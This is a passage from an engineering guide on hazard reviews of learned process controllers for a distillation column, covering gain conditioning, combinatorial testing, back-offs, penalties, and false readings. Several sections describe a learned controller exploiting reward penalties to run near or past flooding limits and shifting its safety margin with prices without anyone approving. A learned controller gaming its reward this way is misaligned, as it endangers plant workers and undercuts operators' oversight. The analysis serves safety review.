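
$$\lambda = \frac{1}{1 - \dfrac{g_{12}\,g_{21}}{g_{11}\,g_{22}}}$$

where $g_{ij}$ is the gain in row *i* and column *j*. It is 61 for the matrix above. Skogestad and Morari (1987), in *Implications of Large RGA Elements on Control Performance*, show that a small relative error in a gain causes a relative change about λ times as large in the corresponding entry of the inverse matrix, which converts desired effects into moves. O'Connor and colleagues consider 12 a reasonable upper limit in practice.

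Distillation columns with very pure products are a standard example of an ill-conditioned plant. Skogestad (1988), in *Robust Control of Ill-Conditioned Plants*, modelled a column with 99% pure products whose controller set the reflux and the boilup (the vapour flow from the reboiler). Reflux and boilup have opposite effects on each product, so even large moves nearly cancel when both rise or fall together. The gain was 0.0139 in this weak direction and 1.972 in the strong direction, where one rises as the other falls. The ratio of the two gains, about 142, is the plant's condition number.

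Skogestad then simulated a controller that used the inverse of the gain matrix. It was supposed to raise the top composition by 1 unit and leave the bottom composition unchanged, and it did so when the flows changed exactly as requested. When the reflux changed by 20% more than requested and the boilup by 20% less, both compositions rose to about 6 units before settling. Skogestad and Morari doubt that engineers can keep such errors much below 10%. For example, if a flow should rise from 100 to 110 but reaches 111, a 1% error in the flow is a 10% error in the change.

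Two separate single-loop controllers were much less sensitive to these errors, but they corrected disturbances in the weak direction very slowly, with a time constant of 30 minutes. Having the controller set the overhead product flow instead of the reflux worked better, and the same 20% errors then made little difference.

Skogestad's model does not include flooding, but the weak direction matters for the example column because increasing steam and reflux together also raises the differential pressure. If the predictor slightly underestimates how much purer this makes the products, the policy may learn to increase both more than the column needs, reducing its flooding margin.

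Some columns are less sensitive. O'Connor and colleagues calculate a relative gain of 1.11 for the reboiler temperature and reflux of a debutaniser. Its condition number fell from 11.7 to 2.7 when they rescaled the variables, so a team should agree on the scaling before interpreting a condition number. Skogestad and Morari add that a distillation column's gains may vary widely with operating conditions, but vary together in a way that preserves some independent control of both products. The errors of a neural network fitted to plant data need not preserve that relationship.

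### The same problem in linear controllers

An engineer could fairly object that linear model predictive controllers do all of this too. In one of O'Connor and colleagues' examples, lowering one controlled variable's limit from 1.2 to 1.0 changed the target for one manipulated variable from −10 to +10 and for another from +10 to +0.05. Harb, Sanborn and colleagues explain in *Improved Gain Conditioning for Linear Model Predictive Control* that such a controller may make moves that rely on independent effects that exist only in its model.

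One example is a catalytic cracker with 8 manipulated and 13 controlled variables. Its full gain matrix was well-conditioned, but removing a single controlled variable, as a sensor failure might, left a manipulated variable with almost no independent effect in 4 of the 13 cases. A team reviewing a learned controller should therefore ask how the policy coordinates its moves when an analyser fails.

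Unlike a neural network controller, a linear controller has a gain matrix that engineers can inspect. A debutaniser with 5 manipulated and 8 controlled variables has at most 280 two-by-two submatrices to check. O'Connor and colleagues found 13 with relative gains above 12. They made the gains in 10 of these exactly proportional, so that the controller would no longer treat the two controlled variables as independently controllable, and adjusted the other 3 to reduce their relative gains to 12 or less.

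This inspection is not foolproof. In their first example, raising the gain from 6.1 to 6.6 reduced the relative gain from 61 to 11 but increased that of a neighbouring submatrix from 6.78 to 16.5. They also cite a case at Mitsubishi in which engineers made the controller unstable by removing a gain they considered insignificant.

A neural network's gains are the slopes of its outputs at one state. Software can calculate them, but one check is not enough because the gains change with the state, and a matrix that looks sound at 80 mbar may not apply at 92 mbar. This variation also lets the network represent the reversal at the flood point. A team could calculate the predictor's gains at several hundred states from the historian, with extra states near 90 mbar, and look for high relative gains or gains whose signs contradict the physics. This adapts a check for linear controllers and is not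 an established method for neural networks.

The policy has slopes of its own, which give the change in each setpoint for a small change in a reading. Combined with the plant's gains, they give the joint effect on differential pressure:

$$\frac{d(\Delta P)}{dy} = \sum_i \frac{\partial (\Delta P)}{\partial u_i}\,\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial y}$$

Here *y* is the reading, $u_i$ are the setpoints and Δ*P* is the differential pressure. Suppose a rise of 0.1 percentage point in overhead impurity makes the policy raise steam by 0.2 tonnes an hour and reflux by 1 tonne an hour, and lower the pressure by 0.05 bar. With the gains implied by the first table, these moves raise the differential pressure by 1.4, 0.6 and 0.75 mbar, or 2.75 mbar in total. A team that considered only the steam would see about half of that rise.

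### Counting and testing combinations

If a controller has *n* outputs and each can move up or down, the number of combinations that move exactly *t* of them is

$$\binom{n}{t}\, 2^t$$

The example column has 6 single moves, 12 pairs and 8 triples, so a team can check all 26 with a flooding calculation. A controller with ten outputs has 20 single moves, 180 pairs and 960 triples. At five minutes each, the triples alone would take 80 hours of meetings, and there are 59,048 combinations of all sizes.

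Software testers reduce such numbers with *t*-way combinatorial testing, in which every combination of settings for any *t* variables appears in at least one test. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, show that 13 tests can cover all 960 three-way combinations of ten variables with two settings each. Testing every combination of all ten variables would take 1,024 tests. Thirteen can be enough because each test sets all ten variables and therefore covers 120 three-way combinations.

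The method assumes that a few variables are enough to trigger a failure. In a NASA database application that Kuhn and colleagues describe, single values triggered 67% of failures, and combinations of up to three triggered 98%. A tutorial from SBA Research (2019) reports no known failure that needed more than six variables. It suggests this is because most "if" and "while" statements in program code depend on only a few conditions.

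A neural network has no such statements to limit how many inputs act together. NIST makes a similar point about testing methods based on program structure, since a network's behaviour depends on connections formed from data. Experiments on other kinds of network give mixed results. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) used the results of disturbing the inputs of image and text classifiers in one or two ways to predict accuracy under three or four disturbances, with an aggregate error below 7%. But *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) concludes from an experiment with an object detector that statistics from t-way tests do not reproduce the developer's quality measures. Neither experiment involved a controller, and a small aggregate error does not rule out a large error for the one combination that floods the column.

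The plant can violate the assumption even if the network does not. These four tests cover every pair of settings for the column's three setpoints:

| Steam | Reflux | Column pressure | Differential pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Normal | 80 mbar |
| At limit | At limit | Normal | 93 mbar |
| At limit | Normal | At limit | 93 mbar |
| Normal | At limit | At limit | 92 mbar |

None of these combinations floods the column, because flooding takes all three moves. The controller would therefore pass if the team counted only floods as failures, but testing against the 90 mbar limit would reveal three failures. With ten outputs that each add 2 mbar, flooding would take eight simultaneous moves, and even a six-way test set is not guaranteed to include such a combination.

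When the effects are additive, the team can set every output to whichever of its limits raises the differential pressure most and add up the effects, without testing combinations. Combinatorial testing is more useful for finding unexpected interactions. Like context tables, though, it can miss a dangerous region that lies between two of the levels the team chooses.

The team also has to decide which variables to test. It can run combinations of setpoints in a plant simulator to find the dangerous ones, but the policy may never output them. Feeding the policy combinations of readings shows which setpoints it would output, though many artificial combinations, such as very high steam flow with very low differential pressure, could not occur on the plant.

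### Wording the deviation

A team could list the outputs, such as "more steam, more reflux and less column pressure". This is clear, but each combination needs its own row, and the list leaves out how far the setpoints have to move. Two large moves and a small one may flood the column just as three moderate ones do.

It is usually better to describe the outputs' joint effect on each constraint. The team applies the guide word "more" to a parameter such as "combined effect of the setpoints on differential pressure". With ten outputs and six constraints, the list then needs six rows instead of hundreds. The team has to know roughly how much each output contributes, from a calculation or a plant test, and it will still miss effects on any constraint it has not listed.

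The entry still needs to name the controller's action and, as in STPA, the state in which it happens, because "high differential pressure" alone is only a consequence. Large joint moves in the weak direction deserve a separate row, because they can upset both products without breaking the differential pressure limit. For the example column, the row for flooding could read:

| Worksheet column | Entry |
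|---|---|
| Deviation | With the column at 80 mbar and both products off specification, the controller writes steam, reflux and column pressure setpoints that are each within their limits but together would take the differential pressure above 90 mbar |
| Causes | The reward favours purity over a small excess above 90 mbar; the predictor has little data with all three setpoints at their limits; the predictor underestimates how much purer steam and reflux together make the products |
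| Consequences | With all three setpoints at their limits, the differential pressure heads for 99 mbar; the column floods at 96 mbar and both products become less pure |
| Safeguards | The separate setpoint limits do not prevent this; the alarm at 90 mbar helps only if the operator has time to respond before 96 mbar |
| Actions | Check all 26 combinations with a flooding calculation that includes interactions; calculate the policy's joint response at several differential pressures; add a check in the DCS on the combined effect of the three setpoints |

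## Prolonged operation at constraints

A learned controller can use up the column's flooding margin by running close to the limit for weeks, even if it never makes a large move. Plants often buy a controller to run this way, because most of the financial benefit of optimising control comes from operating at limits. Running near a limit becomes a deviation when the controller stays there longer, runs closer to the limit, or sits at more limits at once than the designers of the safeguards assumed.

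### Why the best operating point lies at a limit

If every extra tonne of feed earns money, the best feed rate is the highest the column can take. The best operating point lies inside the limits only where some cost grows fast enough to cancel the gain, and the equipment often reaches a limit first. Nabil, Narasimhan and Skogestad (2014), in *Profitable and dynamically feasible operating point selection for constrained processes*, note that some or all constraints are often active at the optimum, meaning that the plant operates exactly at them. The Big West debutaniser ran this way before it had a learned controller. According to PTQ, gasoline was usually worth more than the olefin stream, so operators raised reflux and reboiler duty together until they reached a product specification or the flood point.

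Not every limit is active. *Active Constraint Regions for Economically Optimal Operation of Distillation Columns* (2011) points out that it can pay to make one product purer than its specification. This would be the case, for example, when steam is cheap and the overhead product is valuable, because purer bottoms contain less of the valuable component.

Krishnamoorthy and Skogestad (2020) describe the simplest approach, active constraint control, which holds the active constraints at their limits, possibly with a safety margin. The number of active constraints matters to a review team because it affects how much room the controller has to respond to a disturbance. When a heavier feed reaches the example column, correcting the overhead impurity takes more steam and reflux, which raises the differential pressure. Slack in either the impurity or the differential pressure could absorb the change.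 If the controller already holds both at their limits, one of them may have to exceed its limit.

### The back-off calculation

If a plant operated exactly at a limit, disturbances would push it over, so engineers set the average operating point some distance inside the limit. In *Economic assessment of alternatives in optimizing control*, Figueroa, Bahri and colleagues (1994) call this distance the back-off and measure its cost in lost profit. According to *A mixed-integer formulation for back-off under constrained predictive control*, the best back-off depends on the plant dynamics, the expected disturbances and the control system. Engineers therefore have to recalculate the back-off when they replace the control system.

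If the differential pressure varies normally around an average μ with standard deviation σ, the share of time above a limit *L* is

$$P(\Delta P > L) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{L-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the example column, take a standard deviation of 2 mbar and the flood point of 96 mbar (illustrative, like all the column's numbers).

| Average | Back-off | Time above 96 mbar | Hours a year |
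|---|---|---|---|
| 90 mbar | 6 mbar | 0.13% | 12 |
| 92 mbar | 4 mbar | 2.3% | 199 |
| 94 mbar | 2 mbar | 15.9% | 1,390 |

Steadier control is worth money because it allows a smaller back-off. If a learned controller halves the standard deviation to 1 mbar, the average can rise from 90 to 93 mbar with the column still above the flood point only 0.13% of the time. But this calculation covers only ordinary variation. A feed surge that adds 4 mbar takes a column from 90 to 94 mbar, or from 93 to 97. Measurement errors also matter more with a smaller back-off. Even at an average reading of 90 mbar, a transmitter that reads 2 mbar low means the true average is 92, and the time above the flood point rises seventeenfold.

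The normal distribution may also be wrong in the tail, where plants have few readings. Cantelli's inequality needs only the average and the standard deviation, and guarantees a violation probability of at most α with a back-off of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}$$

For α = 1% the back-off is 19.9 mbar, compared with 4.7 mbar under the normal assumption. The column would have to run at 76 mbar, below where it runs today. *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2021) reports that controllers designed this way operate far from the constraint, and scales the back-off down by a tunable factor between 0 and 1, which recovers performance but gives up the guarantee.

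### Excursions in real plant data

The 12 hours a year could be hundreds of brief excursions or a few long ones. Each plant reading resembles the one before (autocorrelation) because liquid and heat take time to build up. The table uses a simple model in which each reading depends directly only on the previous one. The average stays at 90 mbar, and only the correlation between readings one minute apart varies.

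| Correlation | Excursions above 96 mbar a year | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 710 | 1 minute |
| 0.95 | 280 | 2.5 minutes |
| 0.99 | 130 | 5.4 minutes |

Higher correlation means fewer but longer excursions, which give liquid more time to collect on the trays. Once the column floods, that liquid keeps the differential pressure high and the model no longer applies. If one in ten of the 130 excursions became a flood that took six hours to clear, the column would be flooded for 78 hours a year instead of 12.

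Autocorrelation also makes short trials unreliable. With a correlation of 0.99, one day's 1,440 readings estimate the average about as precisely as seven independent readings. The standard error is 0.75 mbar, so if the measured average is 90 mbar, the true average could easily be 91.5 mbar. At that average, the process would spend nine times as long above the flood point as it would at 90 mbar.

### What a finite penalty buys

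A reward that deducts points for violations sets a price on them. Suppose each extra millibar of average differential pressure earns *c* points a minute, and the reward deducts *M* points a minute for each millibar above a limit *L*. If the controller can shift the average without changing the variation, the reward is highest where

$$P(\Delta P > L) = \frac{c}{M}$$

The best policy raises the average until the extra deductions from one more small increase cancel the gain. With the column's limit of 90 mbar, a deduction of 1 point and a gain of 0.1 points, that policy averages 87.4 mbar and spends 10% of its time above the limit. If a higher product price doubles the gain to 0.2 points, the average rises to 88.3 mbar and the share of time above the limit to 20%. A controller with prices as an input would therefore change its safety margin with the market, without anyone at the plant approving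 the change.

Many developers use a squared penalty because it is smoother, but this penalty is almost zero close to the limit. In a plant without disturbances, the controller would settle permanently *c*/2*M* above the limit, a small excess of 0.05 mbar here.

Hard constraints are difficult to train with. Mayfrank, Dernek and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Reinforcement Learning of Koopman Models for eNMPC*, first used them for a simulated air separation unit, but training brought no improvement. They attribute this to poor gradient estimates when constraints switched between active and inactive. They then replaced the hard constraints with a squared penalty and moved the bounds slightly inwards. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Koopman eNMPC* (2025) lets training adjust the bounds, and warns that they may become tighter or looser, depending partly on the reward.

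### Back-offs from chance constraints

A joint chance constraint limits the probability that a run breaks any constraint at any time, which makes it stricter than the usual limit on expected violations. *PC-Gym* (2024), a set of benchmark problems for process control, uses that probability as a key metric. For a column that runs continuously, the team has to choose the length of a run. At 90 mbar and a correlation of 0.99, the column is above 96 mbar for 0.13% of the time, but it exceeds that pressure at some point in up to 12% of eight-hour shifts.

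Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020), in *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, set the back-offs as follows:

1. Train the policy without back-offs and simulate it many times.
2. For each constraint and time step, take the distance from the average to a high percentile as the initial back-off.
3. Multiply the back-offs by a scale factor, tighten the limits in the reward by that amount, retrain and simulate again.
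4. Adjust the factor until a cautious statistical estimate of the share of runs without violations reaches the target.

The estimate has to be cautious because a limited number of runs can look good by luck. To claim with 99% confidence that at least 99% of runs will stay within the constraints, a team needs 459 simulated runs without a violation. The test case was a bioreactor that makes a blue pigment. Almost half the runs broke a constraint when the policy was used without back-offs. Adding back-offs allowed the policy to meet the 99% target, and the final product concentration fell from 0.167 to 0.163.

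Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, applied back-offs to another kind of learned controller. The back-offs reduced the product by 2% in the same bioreactor and by 22% in a reactor with a 420 K temperature limit. Model predictive control broke constraints in 53% and 66% of runs, but it ran without the back-off that an engineer would normally add.

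### Violation rates in simulated plants

*Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (Brandner and Lucia, 2025) compares two ways of using reinforcement learning on a simulated polymerisation reactor. In one, the policy set the feed and coolant temperatures directly. In the other, it chose only the parameters of an operating recipe and its conventional control loops. The table compares the results with those of Mayfrank and Pan.

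| Study | Process | Violations without the safer method | Violations with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayfrank and colleagues | Air separation unit | 16.3% of time steps | None in a three-day test |
| Brandner and Lucia | Polymerisation reactor | 1.54% of states | None in 50 batches |
| Pan and colleagues | Bioreactor | 82% of runs | 1% of runs |
| Pan and colleagues | Semi-batch reactor | 44% of runs | 9% of runs |

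The 1.54% is less reassuring than it looks because the units differ. It corresponds to about six violations in an average batch, and the spread is so small that nearly every batch must have had at least one. It also comes from the best of 288 directly trained policies. Only 58 of these finished all their batches, and only two kept violations below 5% of states, although the reward penalised violations heavily.

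In the air separation study, violations fell while savings on electricity rose from 1% to 2%, so reducing violations need not cost money. However, only three of the five training runs improved the controller substantially, and it was tested on the same simulator it was trained on. The controller also solves an optimisation problem at every step, using a learned model, so the result may not carry over to a policy network.

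*Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning-Augmented Model Predictive Control with Gaussian Process Postdecision State-Value Functions* (Li and Lee, 2026) imposes hard limits on a reactor's predicted states. But the prediction sets future disturbances to zero, so a real disturbance can still push the plant past a limit. The reactor stayed well within its limits during the experiment, so the experiment is a poor test of operation at those limits.

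A violation rate also doesn't capture long periods of operation just inside a limit. A controller that runs 0.1 mbar below a pressure limit for a year has a violation rate of zero. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, measures how long recovery from a violation takes, but in training epochs rather than minutes of plant operation.

### More demands on the trip

Suppose a trip shuts off the steam at 96 mbar and fails on 1 demand in 100, where a demand is an occasion when it has to act. The hazard study assumed an average of 80 mbar. Ordinary variation would have to reach eight standard deviations to trip the steam from there, so only faults such as a stuck valve count, perhaps once in ten years. The rate of floods that the trip fails to stop is then

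$$0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.001 \text{ a year}$$

If the controller runs closer to the limit and demands on the trip rise to one a year, the rate becomes 0.01 a year. The risk is ten times higher, although the trip is as reliable as before.

This multiplication works only while demands are rare compared with tests of the trip. At 90 mbar, with 130 excursions a year, it gives 1.3 unprotected floods a year, which is an overestimate. Suppose the trip breaks down once in fifty years and the plant tests it annually. Each breakdown then goes undetected for half a year on average, which gives the 1% failure probability. With 130 demands a year, the first excursion after a breakdown causes an unprotected flood and reveals the fault within days. If the plant then repairs the trip, the rate is about one unprotected flood in fifty years, or 0.02 a year, which is still twenty times the original figure. The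 successful trips also interrupt production, which gives people a reason to raise the trip setting.

### Slow damage and standing alarms

Operating at a limit can cause harm without triggering a trip. Refineries set integrity operating windows, which are ranges for temperature, flow and chemistry that keep corrosion and other damage at the rate the inspection plan assumes. Exceeding many of these limits does little harm at first but a lot if it continues for a long time.

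Suppose reboiler tubes wear out after losing 3 mm of metal, and they lose 0.1 mm a year in normal operation and 0.3 mm a year near their temperature limit. The tubes last about 27 years if operators run them near that limit 5% of the time, but only about 11 years if a controller runs them there 90% of the time. This damage is too slow to appear in 25-minute training episodes, so the reward needs a separate term for it.

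Alarms lose their value in a similar way. When the differential pressure averages 89 mbar, ordinary variation puts it above the column's 90 mbar alarm 31% of the time. Operators soon ignore an alarm that is on so often, or raise its setting. They also have less time to act. If a disturbance raises the differential pressure by 0.5 mbar a minute, a column at 80 mbar floods in 32 minutes and one at 89 mbar in 14. If the alarm has been raised to 94 mbar, an operator who waits for it has 4 minutes.

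### Wording that includes time

As with the eight hours at 89 mbar, no variable is out of range, so a team using guide words has to add duration as a parameter. The following wordings do that, and each takes its threshold from an assumption already in use at the plant.

| Deviation | Source of the threshold |
|---|---|
| More time above 88 mbar in a shift | Time the operators spent there, from the historian |
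| Longer unbroken stay near the tube temperature limit | Time allowed by the integrity operating window |
| More crossings of 96 mbar in a year | Demand rate assumed for the trip |
| More limits active at once | Combinations considered in the hazard study |

The first wording clearly distinguishes the two ways of running the column. The column almost never exceeds 88 mbar when it averages 80 mbar, but it exceeds 88 mbar for about five and a half hours of every eight-hour shift when it averages 89 mbar.

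A time limit allows the column to run above 86 mbar for short periods when this is safe, such as an hour with a difficult feed. An engineer might prefer to lower the limit to 86 mbar, where the column can run permanently, and ignore duration. That is simpler, and the DCS can enforce it, but it rules out those short periods.

For the example column, the entry could read:

| Worksheet column | Entry |
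|---|---|
| Deviation | The controller keeps the differential pressure above 88 mbar for more than two hours in a shift, or for any length of time with both impurities also at their limits |
| Causes | The reward has no term for time near a limit; a higher product price makes the deductions above 90 mbar worth paying; the differential pressure transmitter reads low |
| Consequences | More demands on the steam trip than the hazard study assumed; flooding after a feed surge that the column could have absorbed at 80 mbar; faster wear of the reboiler tubes if the extra steam keeps them near their temperature limit |
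| Safeguards | The 90 mbar alarm sounds too often for operators to rely on it; the steam trip at 96 mbar still works, but its risk calculation assumes one demand in ten years |
| Actions | Calculate the back-off from several weeks of data under the learned controller; display the hours above 88 mbar in each shift; count trip demands and repeat the risk calculation if there is more than one in ten years; ask the inspection engineers how long the reboiler can run near its temperature limit |

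## Outputs that look plausible but are wrong

A plausible but wrong output passes the range check, the rate check and the operator's judgement, but is incorrect for the plant's actual state. For example, one cause in the entry for prolonged operation is a differential pressure transmitter that reads low. The controller then writes ordinary setpoints, no alarm sounds, and the column appears to the operator to have spare capacity.

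Suppose the DCS accepts steam setpoints from 9 to 11 tonnes an hour and changes of up to 0.2 tonnes an hour each minute (these figures, like all those for the column, are illustrative). When the blocked tapping makes the differential pressure read 80 mbar instead of 94, the policy may raise the setpoint from 10.2 to 10.3, which passes both checks. Nobody could tell from 10.3 alone that the steam should have come down. SHARD puts all such values into its single "subtle" class.

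A setpoint of 40 tonnes an hour is also wrong, but it is a detectable fault because a simple limit rejects it. A setpoint of 10.3 when 10.1 would keep both products on specification is a poor but safe choice. It wastes steam, which is a deviation from the column's written intent. To tell a poor choice from a wrong output, the team can ask whether an engineer who knew the column's true state would have stopped the move or only improved on it.

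### Drifting, aged and stale inputs

The simplest cause is a false reading. *Data Quality Over Quantity* mentions that pressure tappings can plug through fouling or cold. A sudden blockage often leaves a flat line that software can look for, but slow drift is harder to find. If a transmitter's reading drifts down by 0.02 mbar a day, the column's ordinary variation of 2 mbar hides the daily change, but after 100 days the reading is 2 mbar low.

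If an impurity reading sticks at the target, the policy stops correcting, but if it sticks slightly above the target, the policy may keep adding steam and reflux because the measured error never shrinks.

Inferentials are models that estimate product quality. Their estimates become wrong when new feeds, fouling or replaced equipment change the plant. According to *Data Quality Over Quantity*, a 2010 survey in Japan found that maintaining these models was a more pressing problem than their accuracy.

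Plants correct an inferential with laboratory results. The operator flips a switch on the screen when someone takes a sample. Once the result arrives, the DCS compares it with the estimate from the sampling time and subtracts the difference from later estimates, usually through a filter that avoids a sudden jump. This correction can introduce an error if the operator flips the switch late. Suppose the impurity is rising by 0.01 percentage point a minute, the estimate is right, and the switch is flipped ten minutes late. The DCS then compares the sample with an estimate 0.1 point higher and subtracts the difference, which makes later estimates 0.1 point too low. The controller can then hold the estimate on target while the product stays off specification until the next accepted sample.

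If an analyser measures every twenty minutes and the policy reads it every minute, the policy gets the same number twenty times. An analyser that hangs can repeat a number for hours. Koelemij (2026), a consultant, argues in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* that stale or misleading data can lead an autonomous system to decisions that are internally logical but unsafe. He is mainly concerned with attackers who manipulate the data, but a hung analyser can cause the same problem without an attacker. Stale values can also enter the training data. If engineers retrieve a weekly laboratory result at hourly intervals, the network is trained on an impurity value that stays constant for days, even when the steam changes.

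### How closed-loop data reverse a gain

A policy can also be wrong when every reading is correct, because it learned from a plant that somebody was already controlling. Let *y* be the departure of the bottoms impurity from its target, *d* the effect of the feed on that impurity, and *u* the change in steam from its normal value, all in scaled units. More steam boils more of the light component out of the bottoms, so

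$$y = d - 0.5\,u$$

Suppose the operators know the feed well and always set *u* = *d*. Their correction removes half of each disturbance, and the historian records only the result.

| Feed effect *d* | Steam change *u* | Recorded impurity *y* |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |

Substituting *d* = *u* gives *y* = 0.5*u*. A model fitted to steam and impurity learns that more steam makes the product less pure, the opposite of the truth. The model fits the training data perfectly. It also passes a test on held-back history, because the operators behaved the same way in those months. *Optimal Causal Imputation for Control* (2017) makes the general point that a low test error does not show that an algorithm has estimated the causal effect.

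The error causes harm once the controller replaces the operators, because steam then no longer follows the feed. Suppose the feed effect stays at 2 and the impurity is 1. The model predicts that cutting steam by 2 units will bring the impurity to zero, but the cut raises it to 2. The next correction is a cut of 4 units, which raises the impurity to 4. The impurity doubles with every correction until steam reaches its lower limit. A policy that moves in small steps reaches the lower limit more slowly, with each step well within the rate limit.

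Process engineers have known about this for decades. *Data Quality Over Quantity* recounts a 1991 paper on neural networks and other empirical models, in which MacGregor and two colleagues described a distillation column under automatic control. More reflux makes the overhead product purer, but the plant's data showed high reflux alongside low purity, because both the controller and the operators added reflux whenever purity fell. *When causation does not imply correlation* (2015) shows more generally that correlations inside a working control loop need not resemble the causal relationships. If the steam effect were −1 instead of −0.5, for example, the data above would show no connection between steam and impurity.

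Real operators are less consistent, which helps. Suppose *u* = *d* + *e*, where *e* is steam variation that has nothing to do with the feed, such as differences between shifts. The fitted slope is then

$$-0.5 + \frac{\sigma_d^2}{\sigma_d^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of each term. If the unrelated variation is half as large as the feed effect, the slope is +0.3, still with the wrong sign. If the two are equal, it is zero. To bring the slope to −0.4, the unrelated variation has to be three times as large as the feed effect.

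The model needs both a measurement of the feed composition and some steam moves that were not a response to the feed. If steam always equals *d*, then even with that measurement, any formula *y* = *ad* + *bu* with *a* + *b* = 0.5 fits the data, so the steam effect *b* could have either sign.

The column's predictor receives a stretch of recent history, so the order of events can sometimes help distinguish cause from effect. *Identifying Causal Structure in Dynamical Systems* (2020) lists the fact that causes precede effects as a basic principle of causal inference. The order helps when operators wait for the impurity to rise before they add steam. But if they add steam on news of a lighter feed, the steam rises before the impurity does, which wrongly suggests that steam raises impurity.

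### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is a plant test in which engineers vary the steam on a schedule fixed in advance. Operators can keep compensating for the feed, provided the scheduled changes are added to their adjustments. Over enough changes, the feed effect averages out, leaving the effect of steam.

The test takes time or harms product quality. In the example, suppose nobody measures the feed, each step lasts two hours, and the engineers want an effect three times its standard error. Steam on the column normally varies with a standard deviation of 0.3 tonnes an hour. With steps of 0.06 tonnes an hour up and down, the test needs 225 steps, or almost 19 days. With steps of 0.15, it needs only 36, or three days, but disturbs both products more. The result holds only near the test conditions, so a test at 80 mbar provides no information about a flooded column.

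Operators who cannot switch off a plant's controllers can vary the setpoints instead. *Causality-Informed Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2023) does this for a tubular furnace, moving one setpoint between 360 and 366 °C and another between 1.5% and 2.5% while the feedback loops keep running. It also imposes a causal structure on the predictor and reports that this is useful with data collected while the loops are running.

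Engineers can instead impose the sign of a gain that they know from physics. *Physics-Constrained Taylor Neural Networks for Learning and Control of Dynamical Systems* (2024) describes two ways to do this: building the sign into the network's architecture, or adding a penalty during training whenever the slope has the wrong sign. The penalty is easier to add to an existing network, but it applies only at the points where training evaluates it, so the slope can still be wrong between those points or outside the data. The architecture enforces the sign everywhere, even in a flooded column, where more steam makes the product worse. In the example column, engineers would have to impose the sign below the flood point and remove the constraint above it, so the model would have to represent where the column floods.

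Knowing the sign of an effect also doesn't determine its size. If engineers force the steam effect to be zero or negative and fit the confounded data above, the best fit is zero, and the model learns that steam has no effect. If they restrict the effect to between −0.7 and −0.3, the best fit is −0.3, the edge of the range nearest the false slope. A gain-constrained network is safer than an unconstrained one, but here its estimate comes from the engineers' range, not the data. They still need a test or a physics-based column model to choose the range.

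### The level reading at Texas City

Before the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, a believable but false reading misled experienced people for hours. The accident is useful here for that reason, although no learned controller was involved. The figures come from the *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

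On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a 52-metre distillation tower pumped liquid in for more than three hours while the valve that should have let it out was closed. The level transmitter covered only a 1.5-metre span near the bottom.

| Time | Reading | Height implied by the reading | Actual height of liquid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
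| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

Ten minutes after the last of these readings, liquid overflowed from the top of the tower. It escaped through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded at 1:20 p.m. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board.

The transmitter measured the buoyancy of a body hanging in the liquid. Once the liquid covered the body, the reading depended only on the liquid's density. Tests after the accident indicated that a submerged transmitter would read 100% in a liquid with 0.705 times the density of water. At 0.55 times, the density of the tower's contents at about 150 °C, it would read 78%. The reading therefore fell steadily as the furnace heated the liquid, even though the tower was filling. The instrument's data sheet dated from 1975, when the tower was used for a different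 process.

The operator at the control board expected the level to fall as the tower heated up, so the falling reading looked right. A separate high-level alarm should have sounded at 2.4 metres but was broken, and its silence seemed to confirm the reading. The transmitter's alarm had been on since the night shift, and operators routinely filled the tower above the alarm level. The sight glass had been too dirty to read for years. An earlier safety review had cited the transmitter and its alarm as reasons why overfilling was not credible.

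Comparing the flows into and out of the tower would have exposed the error. The feed was 20,000 barrels a day, and a faulty meter showed 4,100 barrels a day leaving when there was probably no outflow. Even if the meter had been right, the tower would have been gaining about 660 barrels an hour, or 18% of its volume. But the control system showed the two flows on different screens and did not calculate a balance. After the 1994 explosion at Texaco's Milford Haven plant, the UK's safety regulator had recommended that control systems show an overview of the process and, where appropriate, material balances.

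Automation would not necessarily have made the same mistake. The procedure called for an automatic level loop set at 50%, which would have opened the outlet valve because the false reading never fell below 78% in those hours. A policy trained on the tower's history might have done worse than that loop. Liquid had risen beyond the transmitter's range in 15 of the 19 most recent start-ups, and operators had often run the outlet valve by hand, so the policy could have learned to treat both as normal.

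### Checks that share the error

A common way to monitor a model is to watch its residual, the difference between its predictions and the instrument readings. The residual stays small when the prediction and the reading share the same error. In the confounding example, the model predicts an impurity of 1 when the operators set steam to 2, and the analyser reads 1, so the residual is zero for as long as the operators are in charge. It becomes nonzero only after the controller wrongly cuts steam to zero, when the model predicts an impurity of zero but the impurity rises to 2.

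Drift also leaves almost no residual, because the column's predictor forecasts only fifteen seconds ahead. A drift of 0.02 mbar per day is about 0.0000035 mbar per step, and each new forecast starts from a reading that already contains the earlier drift.

An independent measurement is the best check for a false reading. Markussen and colleagues suggest comparing an AI system's results with those of a different technology. They warn that process measurements alone cannot reveal every unsafe condition, because bad data can mislead both the software and the operator. If two differential pressure transmitters share a tapping and it plugs, both would read 80 mbar. The second instrument also has to work, as the broken alarm at Texas City showed.

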